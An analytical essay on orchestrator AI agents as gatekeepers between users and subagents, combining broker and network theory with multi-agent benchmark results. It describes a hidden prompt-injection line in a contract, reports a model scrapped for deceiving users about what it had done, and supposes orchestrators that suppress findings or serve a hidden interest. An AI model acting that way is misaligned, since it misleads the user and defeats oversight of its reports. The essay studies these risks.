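# Risks of orchestrator agents that control access to other AI agents

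## What does an orchestrator do, and what makes it a gatekeeper?

An orchestrator is an AI agent that takes a user's request, divides it into parts, assigns the parts to other AI agents, called subagents, and reports the result. An agent here is an AI model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as write text. An orchestrator lets many agents work on a large job at the same time and saves the user from managing them, but the user then depends on it for nearly everything they learn about the work. Estate agents and chiefs of staff hold similar positions among people. Social scientists have studied such positions for more than a century, including the power they give, the information their holders filter and the money their holders keep. How far those findings apply to AI is an open question.

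A router is a program or model that only decides which model answers a request. Unlike an orchestrator, it doesn't write instructions or combine answers. The harness is the ordinary software around the agents that carries their messages, holds their permissions and keeps logs. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, for example, describes a service in which the harness passes an agent's tool requests to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and receives the results. The harness follows fixed rules, so if it denies a subagent permission to delete files, the orchestrator's instructions can't change that.

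### Where orchestrators are in use

Programmers encountered orchestrators early. The blogger and developer Willison (2026) wrote in March that the subagent pattern was "widely supported in coding agents now", and linked to several makers' documentation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, comes with ready-made subagents, including one that only searches code and one that gathers material for a plan. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the company's model, Claude, delegates to them on its own when a task fits. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* stated that Codex, the company's rival tool, started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. OpenAI had loosened this rule by September, and at ChatGPT's "Ultra" setting the model may now delegate on its own initiative, so a user can end up with an orchestrator without choosing to have one.

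*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes how Groth runs the Mac software company Cindori alone, with one orchestrator for each product or field of work. Another orchestrator oversees these, follows up on stalled work and sends him a digest every morning. In the two weeks from the end of September 2026, the company's code received 5,001 commits, or saved changes. One product, Backdrop, had 478 proposed changes accepted in those two weeks, about 34 a day. Groth can open any agent's thread, and fresh agents review the work. But nobody reads code closely at that rate, so presumably he now learns most of what he knows about it through the orchestrators.

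*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) presents a prototype from outside programming, designed for the control rooms of open-pit mines. The prototype's orchestrator is the control room's "single point of contact" and passes dispatchers' questions to agents that specialise in areas such as equipment performance.

Personal agents play a similar role for people who have never written a program. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch page, describes a Dot as an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and access to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot asks for approval before sensitive actions and keeps working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent,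 at Dev Day* (2026) reports that when the journalist Casey Newton tried one, it declined a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule and answered questions from a bookkeeper. Meta's Muse, a free agent for consumers, competes for the same role. Such an agent always stands between its user and other parties, and it becomes an orchestrator whenever it hands work to other agents.

### One request, six decisions

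Suppose a user, U, asks an orchestrator, O, to review a supplier's contract before she signs it. O brings in four subagents. A reads the terms, B checks the law, C compares the prices and D examines the supplier's security. All four exchange messages only with O, not with U or one another.

O first divides the task. It turns "Review this contract" into four questions, and anything outside them goes unexamined. If nobody is assigned to check whether the supplier is close to bankruptcy, the final report won't mention it, and U has no list of the questions O did not ask. Each subagent sees even less. C compares prices without learning that A has found a clause allowing yearly increases. U's request leaves the division to O, but the people who set up an orchestrator can decide it beforehand. For example, a sample instruction from OpenAI requires one subagent for each software release, each working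 only from that release's notes.

Next, O chooses which agents will do the work. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes how Claude does this by comparing the task with a short description of each subagent, written by its developer. The mining prototype works in much the same way. U can override the matching by naming the subagent she wants, if she knows it exists. Otherwise she does not learn which candidates O passed over, and those candidates never learn about the job. She may also not know how capable the chosen subagents are, since Anthropic recommends subagents partly for sending tasks to faster, cheaper models. She may not even notice that O delegated the task, because most of the sample programs in Anthropic's guide print only the final result. A developer who wants to confirm that Claude delegated must search the stream of messages for the subagent call.

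The third decision, what to write in the instructions, probably gives O its least visible influence. An ordinary Claude subagent starts without the conversation that led to its task. It has its standing instructions, its tools and usually a file of notes about the project, but the orchestrator passes it only the text of the assignment. Suppose U mentioned at the start that she means to resell the supplier's service. If O leaves this out, B will competently review the law as it applies to an ordinary customer. Nothing in B's assignment would reveal the gap, and U does not ordinarily read the assignment. Some of Anthropic's subagents receive more than this. A "fork" gets a copy of the whole conversation, and a subagent with a messaging tool gets a list of the other named agents it can write to.

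Permissions come fourth, and O has less freedom here. The developer can specify which tools each subagent may use. If the developer leaves the list blank, the subagent gets every tool available to subagents. In Codex, according to OpenAI, subagents inherit the limits the user set for the session, and when one needs new approval, the request appears on the user's screen, labeled with the thread it came from. U can therefore see some of what her subagents try to do, but she is less likely to notice what they lacked permission to do. If D has no web access, it can examine only the security documents O supplied, and unless the report mentions that limit, "no problems found" will look like the result of a full search.

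When the answers arrive, O has to judge them on limited evidence, because it receives only each subagent's final message, not the files the subagent read or the attempts it abandoned. If A calls a liability clause harmless and B calls it dangerous, O may ask again, side with one of them or pass the disagreement on to U. If O sides with A without reporting the disagreement, neither U nor B will learn of it.

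Finally, O reports to the user. According to Anthropic, the orchestrator receives the subagent's report "but may summarize it in its own response", so a developer who wants the user to see the original wording must instruct the orchestrator to preserve it. Three pages from C on pricing may become one sentence, or none. C never receives the finished report, so it cannot object to it. OpenAI's developer service works similarly. A root agent may create a tree of subagents, and OpenAI makes the root agent responsible for combining their responses and giving the final answer.

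U can still reach some of this. A Codex user can type a command to open a subagent's thread and inspect it, and the mining orchestrator cites the chain of calls behind every answer. But these records help only users who check them, and only when they are complete enough. Guerin and colleagues cite forensic work on deployed systems in which investigators often could not tell from the production logs alone which tool an agent had called, or with what inputs.

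### Broker, structural hole, gatekeeper

An intermediary is anyone or anything through which two other parties deal with each other, and a broker is a human or corporate intermediary. The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave the classic description of the broker's position in 1908, when he asked what changes when a group of two becomes a group of three. One of his answers was the *tertius gaudens*, a third party who profits because the other two are rivals or cannot settle matters between themselves. Simmel distinguished this figure from the impartial mediator, who may hold the same position without profiting from it. Likewise, O's position allows it to profit but does not guarantee that it will.

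The American sociologist Ronald Burt turned Simmel's observation into a theory of networks in his 1992 book *Structural Holes*. A structural hole is a missing connection between two parties, which an intermediary can fill. Burt argued that a person who spans many such holes hears things that others do not and can influence what each side learns of the other. Apart from O, the contract review has five parties, U and the four subagents, and none of the ten pairs they form has a direct link. O is a critical intermediary for every pair, meaning that it lies on every path between them. A direct link between C and U would end that for their pair but not for the other nine. This does not determine how much power O has, or for how long. One seemingly important difference from Burt's networks is that holes between people mostly arise because the people have never met, whereas engineers create these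 holes on purpose. Anthropic lists isolation first among the benefits of subagents, since a subagent can go through dozens of files without filling up the main conversation.

A gatekeeper is an intermediary that decides what passes between the parties. A postal service that delivers sealed letters is an intermediary but not a gatekeeper, and the harness is close to that. Claude Code's harness checks a subagent's final message for text that imitates system commands and may add a warning or a backslash, but it never removes or rewords anything. A router is a gatekeeper in one direction only, because it decides where the request goes but leaves the answer alone. O is a gatekeeper in both directions, because it decides which questions reach the subagents and which findings reach U. O also holds much of what one might call operational authority, the say over who receives work, who checks it, whose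 advice counts and who may act. It shares the say over who may act with the harness and with the people who configured it.

### Three ways to a bad report

Suppose C finds a clause that lets the supplier raise its price without limit after the first year, but O's report doesn't mention it, and U signs. The omission could have three quite different causes, which all look the same to U.

O may simply have lost the clause by mistake while compressing four reports. *Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026) describes a version of this fault in which one agent's summary omits distinctions that another agent needs, so the second agent works from well-formed but distorted content. The paper's framework is conceptual, its predictions are still untested, and it gives no rate for the fault. Developers evidently expect such errors, since OpenAI's sample instruction for the orchestrator includes "Do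 not invent missing details."

Or an outsider misled it. The supplier, for example, could have hidden a line in the contract, in white type on a white page, telling any AI reader that U has already approved the prices. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a survey (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), covers it along with two related threats, malicious instructions that spread from one agent to the next like a computer virus and attackers who impersonate a trusted agent. An orchestrator gives prompt injection another target, because a line that fools C may reach O in C's answer. The harness's check for imitated commands offers some protection, but it would probably miss a false statement in ordinary prose that doesn't imitate a command.

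The remaining possibility is that O served an interest other than U's. That interest may be its developer's. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. This gives Meta a motive to have Muse steer users towards purchases, but does not show that Muse does so. The interest may also be the agent's own goal, produced unintentionally by its training. A case from September 2026 shows how hard this is to establish. OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. An orchestrator with that habit might tell U that C had checked the prices when C had never run. That would be more than a mistake, but it would not show what goal, if any, lay behind the deception.

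These cases have different causes, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Errors depend on the model's ability. They may have a pattern (a model might tend to drop whatever comes last), but there is no reason to expect the pattern to favour anyone's financial interests, and better models should make fewer errors. A successful injection depends on the planted text, so deleting the hidden line should restore the price clause to the report. If an orchestrator serves another interest, its failures should consistently favour that interest, and greater ability might only make it better at this. An experiment in which an orchestrator loses findings while summarising therefore measures its reliability, but doesn't test whether it serves another interest. An experiment with a planted instruction measures how easily outsiders can manipulate it. A business model like Muse's is evidence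 of the developer's incentives, but to find out whether they affect the agent, someone would still have to compare its recommendations when its maker has a stake in the outcome with those when its maker has none.

The cases can also overlap. A developer that earns a commission on signed contracts has little reason to look for errors that produce signatures, so such errors could go uncorrected for years even though nobody designed them. The omissions would then tend to favour the developer without the orchestrator aiming to do so, and someone who tested only whom the omissions favoured would mistake their cause.

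## What good does an intermediary do?

An orchestrator that omits a price clause leaves U worse off only if she would have found the clause on her own, and she might have missed it too. Research on human brokers gives some reason to think that people who connect separate groups notice things that nobody inside those groups does.

Burt's *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004) studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. The company had many structural holes: of the 514 working connections among 89 of the most senior managers, only 15 ran directly between business units. In a web survey, Burt asked all the managers whom they discussed supply-chain matters with and what one thing they would change, and received 455 ideas. Two senior executives from different business units then rated each idea, without knowing whose it was, on a five-point scale for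 the value it could generate if well executed.

Burt measured brokerage by its opposite, "network constraint", which is high when a manager's contacts mostly talk to one another or to the same central person. He calculated the share of the manager's network time tied up in each contact, directly or through others, then squared the shares and added them. Ideas from the least constrained third or so of managers were rated 2.4 on average, against 1.5 for ideas from the most constrained. Both judges dismissed 14% of the first group's ideas and 43% of the second's. People in senior jobs also had better-rated ideas, but that difference disappeared among managers with equal constraint.

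The study's ratings were guesses about the ideas' value, since nobody had carried them out. A single survey also can't show whether varied contacts produce good ideas or people with good ideas attract varied contacts. Burt was careful about this, writing that "networks do not act, they are a context for action".

He also listed four things a broker can do, from the simplest to the hardest: tell each side about the other's difficulties, carry a good practice across, spot an analogy between groups that seem unrelated, and combine what both know into something new. O could help U most by doing the last. Suppose A reports that the contract binds U for five years, and C reports that the supplier may raise its prices every year. Neither finding is alarming by itself. Only O has both findings, so only O can see that U would be stuck paying whatever the supplier chose to charge.

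The comparison with people is weaker in one respect. In Burt's account, brokers benefit because separate groups think differently. Four subagents running on the same model have read different documents, but they probably don't think very differently.

Brokerage doesn't always help among people either. Kwon, Rondi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Brokerage*, reviewed 170 studies and found mixed results, with benefits that depended on many conditions. One condition is whether the broker keeps the two sides apart and carries everything between them, or introduces them to each other. According to research that Kwon and colleagues cite, separation works better in competitive markets where few people know one another, and introductions work better in cooperative settings with many ties. Separation gives the broker access to new information, but introductions help people combine ideas and put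 them into practice. If these findings apply to AI, the usual orchestrator has an odd design, because it separates subagents that are cooperating on one job. Whether they apply is very uncertain, since the review excluded nonhuman networks and computer simulations.

Brokerage lets people trade and cooperate when they otherwise couldn't, but it also gives the broker a chance to exploit them. Burt notes that brokers profit in organised crime and fraud as well as in supply chains. Even an honest broker may keep part of the gain as rent.

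### The same models with and without an orchestrator

With AI agents, researchers can keep the workers and the task the same and change only who talks to whom, which Burt could not do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, with matched computing budgets. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. A centralised team had an orchestrator that assigned the work, checked the answers and combined them. A hybrid team had an orchestrator plus some direct links between subagents.

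The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the six task sets, and each team's change relative to it. The 81% gain in financial analysis, for example, means success rose from 35% to 63%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
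| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

On the sixth set, which consisted of command-line tasks, the centralised teams lost 19% and the independent ones gained 2%. Overall, centralised teams succeeded an average of 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%.

The work records help explain the extremes. For a financial question, three subagents could work at the same time, one reading the news, one reading the company's official filings and one looking at its operations. A single agent had to search these one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent built a diorite wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting. The orchestrator assigned the recipe to one subagent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third subagent did anything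 necessary.

The financial result is the best evidence in favour of orchestrators, but it mostly supports dividing the work. Independent teams, with nobody comparing their answers, got a 57% gain. Adding an orchestrator raised the gain to 81%, and letting the agents debate instead raised it to 75%. The debating teams did better than the orchestrated ones in three of the table's five rows.

A team also doesn't seem to need an especially strong orchestrator. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on the web research tasks, teams with strong subagents beat teams with a strong orchestrator in all three companies' model families.

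### How far errors spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused in each kind of team, using the text the agents produced along the way. With a single agent set at 1, the figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. The failure rate rose much less, from 53% of tasks for single agents to 63% for independent teams, a relative increase of less than a fifth. Once the analysis took account of other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, the measure of extra work no longer predicted performance by itself. But the better a single agent already did on a task, the more strongly a high figure was associated with worse results.

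The rates of particular errors are easier to interpret. Agents contradicted themselves or their own premises at a rate of 16.8% in independent teams, 11.5% in decentralised teams and 9.1% in centralised ones. The corresponding rates for leaving out something already established that the next step needed were 24.1%, 11.2% and 8.3%. Comparing the answers therefore helps a good deal, and it seems to help slightly more when one agent does it than when all of them do. The second measure, though, covers information missing from a step of the work, not findings that never reach the user.

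Other research complicates this ranking. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, cites work in which decentralised teams absorbed local errors before they spread, and teams that shared a pool of information were the most vulnerable. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors starting at the orchestrator spread much further than errors starting at a subagent.

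### Better models and real customers

In the 260 configurations, extra agents tended to help when a single agent succeeded on less than about 45% of tasks, and to hurt above that. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in 2026, calls this a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The strongest models tested all date from 2025. If the rule still holds, an orchestrator is less useful for newer models on the same tasks, though people may also be giving them harder ones.

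Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, with an AI model playing the customer. Their team of agents had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on company policy. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations for airlines, shops and telephone companies. The team of agents did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. Splitting the decision from the action also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which was the main reason to expect a benefit.

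This team was seriously handicapped because the orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the database agent's tools and sometimes ordered it to use tools that didn't exist. When ordered to change a record, the database agent did exactly as told only 25% of the time. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72%, but that trial covered just 18 orders, and Yang and Shi did not rerun the full experiment. Many conversations also ran out of their allowance of tokens, the units of text that models process. Without that limit, the team at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times its typical token use. The result is therefore weak evidence about well-built orchestrators, but it does show how much a team can lose when the orchestrator doesn't know what the agent it directs can do.

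### In sequence, in parallel or in layers

An orchestrator can also help by choosing the order of the work. *The Orchestrator Bottleneck* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, treats this as an optimisation problem. The orchestrator knows what each agent can do and what it costs, and maps which parts of the task depend on others. It then picks the arrangement with the lowest combined cost and delay.

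In the contract review, if B can't judge the liability clause until A has found it, the two should work in sequence. D's security check depends on neither, so it can run in parallel. If that check is a large job, D could hand parts of it to its own agents, which adds a layer of delegation.

Paul and Nandy tested their orchestrator on document processing, compliance review and the sorting of technical incidents. It cost 28–42% less than always working in sequence, and quality fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. However, always working in sequence is a fairly weak baseline. When a task split easily into parts, a system that always worked in parallel finished sooner because it spent no time choosing an approach. Adding layers stopped being worthwhile once coordination used about 15% of all tokens.

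No arrangement of agents seems to be best everywhere. *An Exact Generate-Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling Across Orchestration Architectures* (2026) compared eight arrangements, and none performed best across models and tasks. In all eight, one manager read the reports and wrote the final answer. Larger teams helped a lot with arithmetic word problems but little with multiple-choice questions.

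### Catching a contradiction, or burying it

That comparison also separated whether the workers' proposals contain the right answer from what happens to that answer afterwards. A team's score normally mixes the two. Adding workers can make it more likely that one of them proposes the right answer, but what happens to it then depends on whoever combines the proposals.

When subagents A and B disagree about the liability clause, only the orchestrator, O, can notice and send both back to the text, because both answers go only to O. For the same reason, O can hide the disagreement, so a consistent report is weak evidence that the subagents agreed. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) notes that a lead agent can enforce consistency but is also a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

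An orchestrator that sees everything can still miss mistakes. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) compared a single decision-maker that received all the observations, perfectly merged, with a group of agents that each saw part of the situation and had to talk it over. With two models, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, the single decision-maker did worse, apparently because discussion gave the agents a chance to reconsider. An orchestrator that collects subagents' reports without questioning the subagents about them might miss the same chance.

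### Doing without one

What U loses by dropping O depends on what replaces it. If the subagents debate among themselves instead, she loses little accuracy on the evidence so far. In financial analysis, success falls from 63% to 61%. She also saves little work, since debating teams took 26 turns on average, compared with 28 for orchestrated teams and seven for a single agent. The difference may grow with the size of the team. Linking U and four subagents directly to one another takes ten connections, while linking each of them only to O takes five. With 20 subagents, the numbers are 210 and 21.

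She would also lose the shortcuts that a centre provides. When Burt removed the headquarters managers from his map of the 89 senior people, the average distance between those who remained rose from 3.2 steps to 5.2. That was only a calculation. People in a real company would presumably have made new contacts, but subagents can't unless somebody gives them the means.

If the subagents work independently, U loses the comparison of answers, and success in financial analysis falls to about 55%. A second orchestrator could provide another comparison, but she would pay for much of the coordination twice. Without an orchestrator, she would have to combine A's report on the five-year term with C's report on the yearly price increases herself.

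## When does standing between others give power, and does it last?

The more U would lose by dropping O, the more power O has over her. The American sociologist Richard Emerson argued in his 1962 article *Power-Dependence Relations* that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. U's dependence on O rises with how much she values what she gets through O, and falls with how easily she could get it elsewhere. She depends on O heavily if she needs the contract review tonight and knows of no other orchestrator, but hardly at all if a lawyer down the corridor could do it, even though O works the same way in both cases.

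Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, and each side can have some over the other. O's maker wants U's subscription, so she has some power over the maker, though not much if the maker has millions of other subscribers. Emerson described four ways for the weaker side to improve its position. U could come to want the result less, find another source for it, join forces with other users or make herself more valuable to the maker. The theory fits the subagents less well, because Emerson defined dependence partly by what a party wants, and it isn't clear that A or B wants anything from O.

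Being in the middle does not guarantee power, as Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues showed in a 1983 experiment reported in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks*. Five people, who can be pictured in a row and numbered 1 to 5, bargained by computer over how to divide points. Each could make a worthwhile deal only with a neighbour, and could complete only one deal per round. Person 3 was the most central, but persons 2 and 4 won the larger shares. If person 3 demanded too much, person 2 could instead deal with person 1, who had no other good partner, and person 4 could do the same with person 5.

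In the experiment, a deal with one neighbour ruled out a deal with the other, whereas O can use A's and B's reports together. In 1988 Yamagishi, Gillmore and Cook found that the centre does have the advantage when exchanges complement one another like this. O's central position therefore probably gives it some power, but how much still depends on U's alternatives.

### Counting the pairs that need O

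Network researchers often measure an intermediary's position by its betweenness. For each pair of parties, they calculate the share of the shortest paths between the two that runs through the intermediary, then add up these shares over all pairs. Criticality also counts longer paths. O's criticality for U and A is the share of all paths between them that runs through O. If that share is 1, O is critical for the two.

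Sims and Gilles (2016), in *Middlemen and Contestation in Directed Networks*, built a measure for whole networks that gives an intermediary credit only for pairs that cannot go around it. They count the pairs who can reach each other while the intermediary is there but not once it is gone. U-to-A and A-to-U count separately, since some channels carry messages only one way. They then divide by the number of pairs who can reach each other but have no direct link, which are all the pairs that anybody could broker:

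middleman measure = pairs the intermediary can cut off ÷ pairs without a direct link

The result lies between 0 and 1. In the contract review, with two-way links throughout, it comes out as follows.

| Arrangement | O's betweenness | Pairs O can cut off | Pairs without a direct link | Middleman measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: O has a link to U, A, B, C and D | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Star plus a direct line from U to A | 18 | 18 | 18 | 1 |
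| Star plus a chain U–A–B–C–D | 9 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Star plus a second orchestrator with links to everyone | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The direct line from U to A reduces the number of pairs that O brokers from 20 to 18, but the measure stays at 1. Those two pairs no longer need a broker, so they drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. A measure of 1 means that O brokers every pair that needs a broker, even if there are few such pairs. The count is more useful than the measure for U, who can now ask A about the liability clause herself.

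The chain makes O dispensable with only four links, rather than the ten needed to connect everyone directly. It gives every pair a way around O, provided the subagents pass messages on. Sims and Gilles define a middleman's robustness as the smallest number of one-way links that would give every pair such a route. O's robustness is five, with the links arranged in a ring from U through the four subagents and back to her.

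Adding a second orchestrator, P, reduces O's measure to zero. If the subagents can relay messages, O still lies on nine of the ten paths from U to A, so its criticality for U and A is 0.9. But U can reach A through P alone, so a criticality of 0.9 doesn't mean that O is nearly indispensable.

Betweenness can be misleading in the same way. Sims and Gilles reanalyzed a 1987 study of who asked whom for advice among 21 managers at one company. Manager 18 had the highest betweenness, but every pair who could communicate through manager 18 could also do so through someone else. Manager 15 had well under half that betweenness but was the only route for 34 pairs. The original study also identified manager 15 as important.

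The middleman measure also has flaws. It gives every pair the same weight, although only eight of O's 20 pairs include U, and B and D may have nothing to tell each other. It also counts a route even if nobody uses it. If U's company installs P and she never opens it, O's measure drops to zero even though everything she learns still comes through O. Being able to switch to P does make her less dependent on O, but only if she remembers that P is there and has some reason to suspect O's report.

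The result also depends on which parties are included. The table leaves out the harness that carries the messages. O and P look like two separate routes, but if they run on the same harness, a fault in it closes both. If the harness were included as a party, it would be critical for every pair in the review. This doesn't make it a gatekeeper, but it gives a good deal of potential power to whoever can change its rules, including the rule that A may write to O and not to U.

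### Why people might form a star anyway

Engineers drew the star in the contract review, whereas *Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005; final version published in 2007) models what happens when people choose their own links. In the model, any two people who can reach each other create one unit of surplus, the total value that a deal produces for everyone involved. If they have a direct link, they split it in half. If one critical intermediary stands between them, each of the three gets a third. Intermediaries that the pair could go around get nothing. Both people must agree to a link, and each pays a fixed cost for it.

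Suppose six people form a star and each link costs the people at both ends a quarter of a unit. After costs, the person at the centre earns 4.6 units and each of the others earns 1.6. Two of the others could link up and stop sharing with the centre, which would raise each one's share of their joint surplus from a third to a half. But that gain of a sixth is smaller than the quarter the link would cost each of them, so they don't form it. Nobody in the model starts out cleverer or better connected than anyone else, so the difference in earnings comes entirely from position.

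In a ring, nobody is critical and everybody earns the same, but two people on opposite sides can gain by linking to each other and each dropping one of their old links. This turns the ring into a line with the two of them in the middle, where they collect more from other people's dealings than they give up from their own. Goyal and Vega-Redondo proved that in a large population only the star survives such moves, as long as a link costs between a sixth and a half of a unit. At somewhat higher costs, an empty network also survives, because no two people would pay for the first link by themselves.

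The proof assumes that people keep their side of a bargain. If two people each expect the other to keep a link she had promised to drop, the ring can last. Goyal and Vega-Redondo argue that the ring would still be fragile, since losing a single link by chance can set off a series of moves ending in a star. They expect several smaller hubs instead of one centre if each person can manage only a few links.

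People playing a similar game did not behave as the theorem predicts. *Brokerage* (Choi, Goyal and Moisan, 2020) found that groups of 50 formed loops under this way of sharing the surplus. The leading broker under that rule stayed in the lead from one ten-second interval to the next only about 30% of the time, compared with nearly always under two other pricing rules.

The star falls apart if a link costs less than a sixth of what a pair gains, because the people on its edge would then rather connect directly. The cost of a link between AI agents is hard to estimate. A channel between two programs costs little to set up, but every message through it uses tokens. Subagents also don't choose their links, so the model probably applies better to the companies around an orchestrator. The makers of the 4,000 or so apps that work with OpenAI's Dots each need one connection to the agent, whereas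 connecting all the apps to one another would take about eight million. Each new app makes the agent more useful, and each new user gives app makers more reason to join.

### The Medici

The best-known historical case of power through brokerage is Florence around 1434, when Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile and took control of the city. John Padgett and Christopher Ansell argued in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici* (1993) that his success owed much to his family's position among the city's elite houses. The Medici's supporters had few ties to one another, so they could work together only through the Medici. The family's opponents had many ties among themselves but no obvious leader, and they failed to act together when the crisis came.

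Information travelled partly through marriages. In the network of 32 houses that Sims and Gilles reanalysed, 11 belonged to the Medici faction and 21 to the opposing one, and only three of 31 marriages linked the two factions. Removing the Medici splits the main body of the network into its two factions, but removing the Pazzi or the Albizzi, the other houses at the border, does not.

But whether the Medici have the highest middleman score depends on how information flowed between families joined by marriage. If it flowed only from a bride's family to her husband's, the Medici score 0.27, behind the Pazzi (0.50), the Albizzi (0.36) and the Peruzzi (0.29). If it flowed both ways, the Medici lead with 0.47, and the next-highest houses score 0.21. On the one-way map, four more marriages in the right places would have made the Medici dispensable, while it would have taken six to make the Pazzi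 dispensable.

The Pazzi never ruled Florence, so the number of pairs of families a house could cut off from each other can't be the whole explanation. It seems to matter more which families they were. The Medici stood between two groups that had hardly any other contact, and they also owned one of the largest banks in Europe. They dominated the city for most of the next 60 years, during which they presumably relied on money and public offices at least as much as on marriages made in the 1420s. If so, brokerage helped the Medici gain power, but other things helped them keep it. We can't tell from one city how much each contributed.

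### How brokers lose their place

A broker can lose its advantage when others copy it. Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt modeled this in *Dynamics of Networks if Everyone Strives for Structural Holes* (2008), where everyone tries to have contacts who don't know one another. In a star network, the people linked only to the center do badly, so they look for other links. The benefits usually end up evenly spread. In a typical stable network, people form two equal camps, and each person is linked to everyone in the opposite camp and nobody in their own. Everyone then connects people who have no direct link, but so many others connect the same people that nobody is indispensable.

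This contradicts Goyal and Vega-Redondo's result because brokers in their model can profit from any pair in the network who can't reach each other without going through them, while Buskens and van de Rijt's brokers profit only from gaps between their own contacts. A personal agent that thousands of companies must go through to reach a customer looks more like Goyal and Vega-Redondo's brokers, while an orchestrator that U could replace with any of five similar products looks more like Buskens and van de Rijt's.

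Even without competition, relationships that bridge separate groups tend not to last. In *Bridge Decay* (2002), Burt followed the working relationships of bankers at a large firm over four years. About nine in ten of the bridging relationships were gone a year later. Bankers with more experience of such relationships lost them more slowly, so maintaining them seems to be partly a skill.

*Stabilizing brokerage* (Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom, 2011) also considers brokerage fragile, and identifies three mechanisms that can stabilise it. Social isolation keeps the broker apart from the groups it connects, broker capture ties it to one of them, and organisational grafting attaches the role to an organisation. The paper suggests that grafting may be the most stable and effective of the three, though it also demands the most from surrounding institutions. An orchestrator from a company that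 also supplies the subagents is close to a captured broker. Capture could keep the orchestrator in place for a long time without making it any better for U.

A broker can also lose the position by losing people's trust. *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, a systematic review, describes an argument from social capital theory that a broker who proves untrustworthy would lose the benefits of brokerage, so brokers are under pressure to behave well. It also cites research in Chinese and Taiwanese technology firms, where colleagues considered go-betweens more trustworthy than other people. This pressure works only if someone finds out that the broker has misbehaved. Two departments with the same broker will sooner or later meet and compare what they were told, but U and C never will unless someone gives them a way to. If O leaves out C's finding about the price clause,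 U may well go on trusting O.

### Seeming neutral

Whether people trust a broker also depends on whose side they think it is on. Gould and Fernandez classified brokers by the groups that the broker and the two other parties belong to. *A Weighted and Normalized Gould–Fernandez brokerage measure* (Zádor, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes the five resulting roles. A coordinator connects members of its own group. A gatekeeper decides whether outsiders get access to its group, and a representative speaks for its group to outsiders. An itinerant broker connects two members of a group it doesn't belong to, and a liaison connects two groups while belonging to neither. "Gatekeeper" has a narrower meaning here than usual.

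In the contract review, O can fill more than one of these roles while doing the same work. If O belongs on U's side, it is her gatekeeper when it decides which findings reach her. If O's maker also sells the subagents, one could equally say that O belongs on their side and represents them to her. U probably thinks of O as a liaison, with no side. All three descriptions fit the same five links, so neither betweenness nor the middleman measure could distinguish them.

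A broker's influence can depend heavily on appearing neutral. In *A Dilemma of State Power*, Fernandez and Gould (1994) studied which organisations involved in American health policy others regarded as influential. Government bodies gained influence from brokering between other organisations, but only if they didn't take public positions on the issues. An agency that used its position as a broker to push for a policy risked losing the influence that position had given it. Padgett and Ansell similarly described Cosimo de' Medici as a man whose aims nobody could quite make out.

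If the same holds for AI, an orchestrator has an advantage over a government agency, because users may see it as a tool and never ask whose interests it serves. Its maker would then have a reason to hide any financial stake, since a visible commission on every signed contract would make U read the report more sceptically. This is an inference, though, because Fernandez and Gould studied organisations that knew each other well and watched each other's public actions. A software user may react quite differently.

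### What could strengthen an orchestrator's position

Some of the things that weaken a human broker's position over time affect O less. The channel between O and A doesn't lapse from disuse, and the subagents can't make contacts of their own. The star network in the contract review will therefore last until somebody changes it, however inconvenient it becomes for everyone at its edge.

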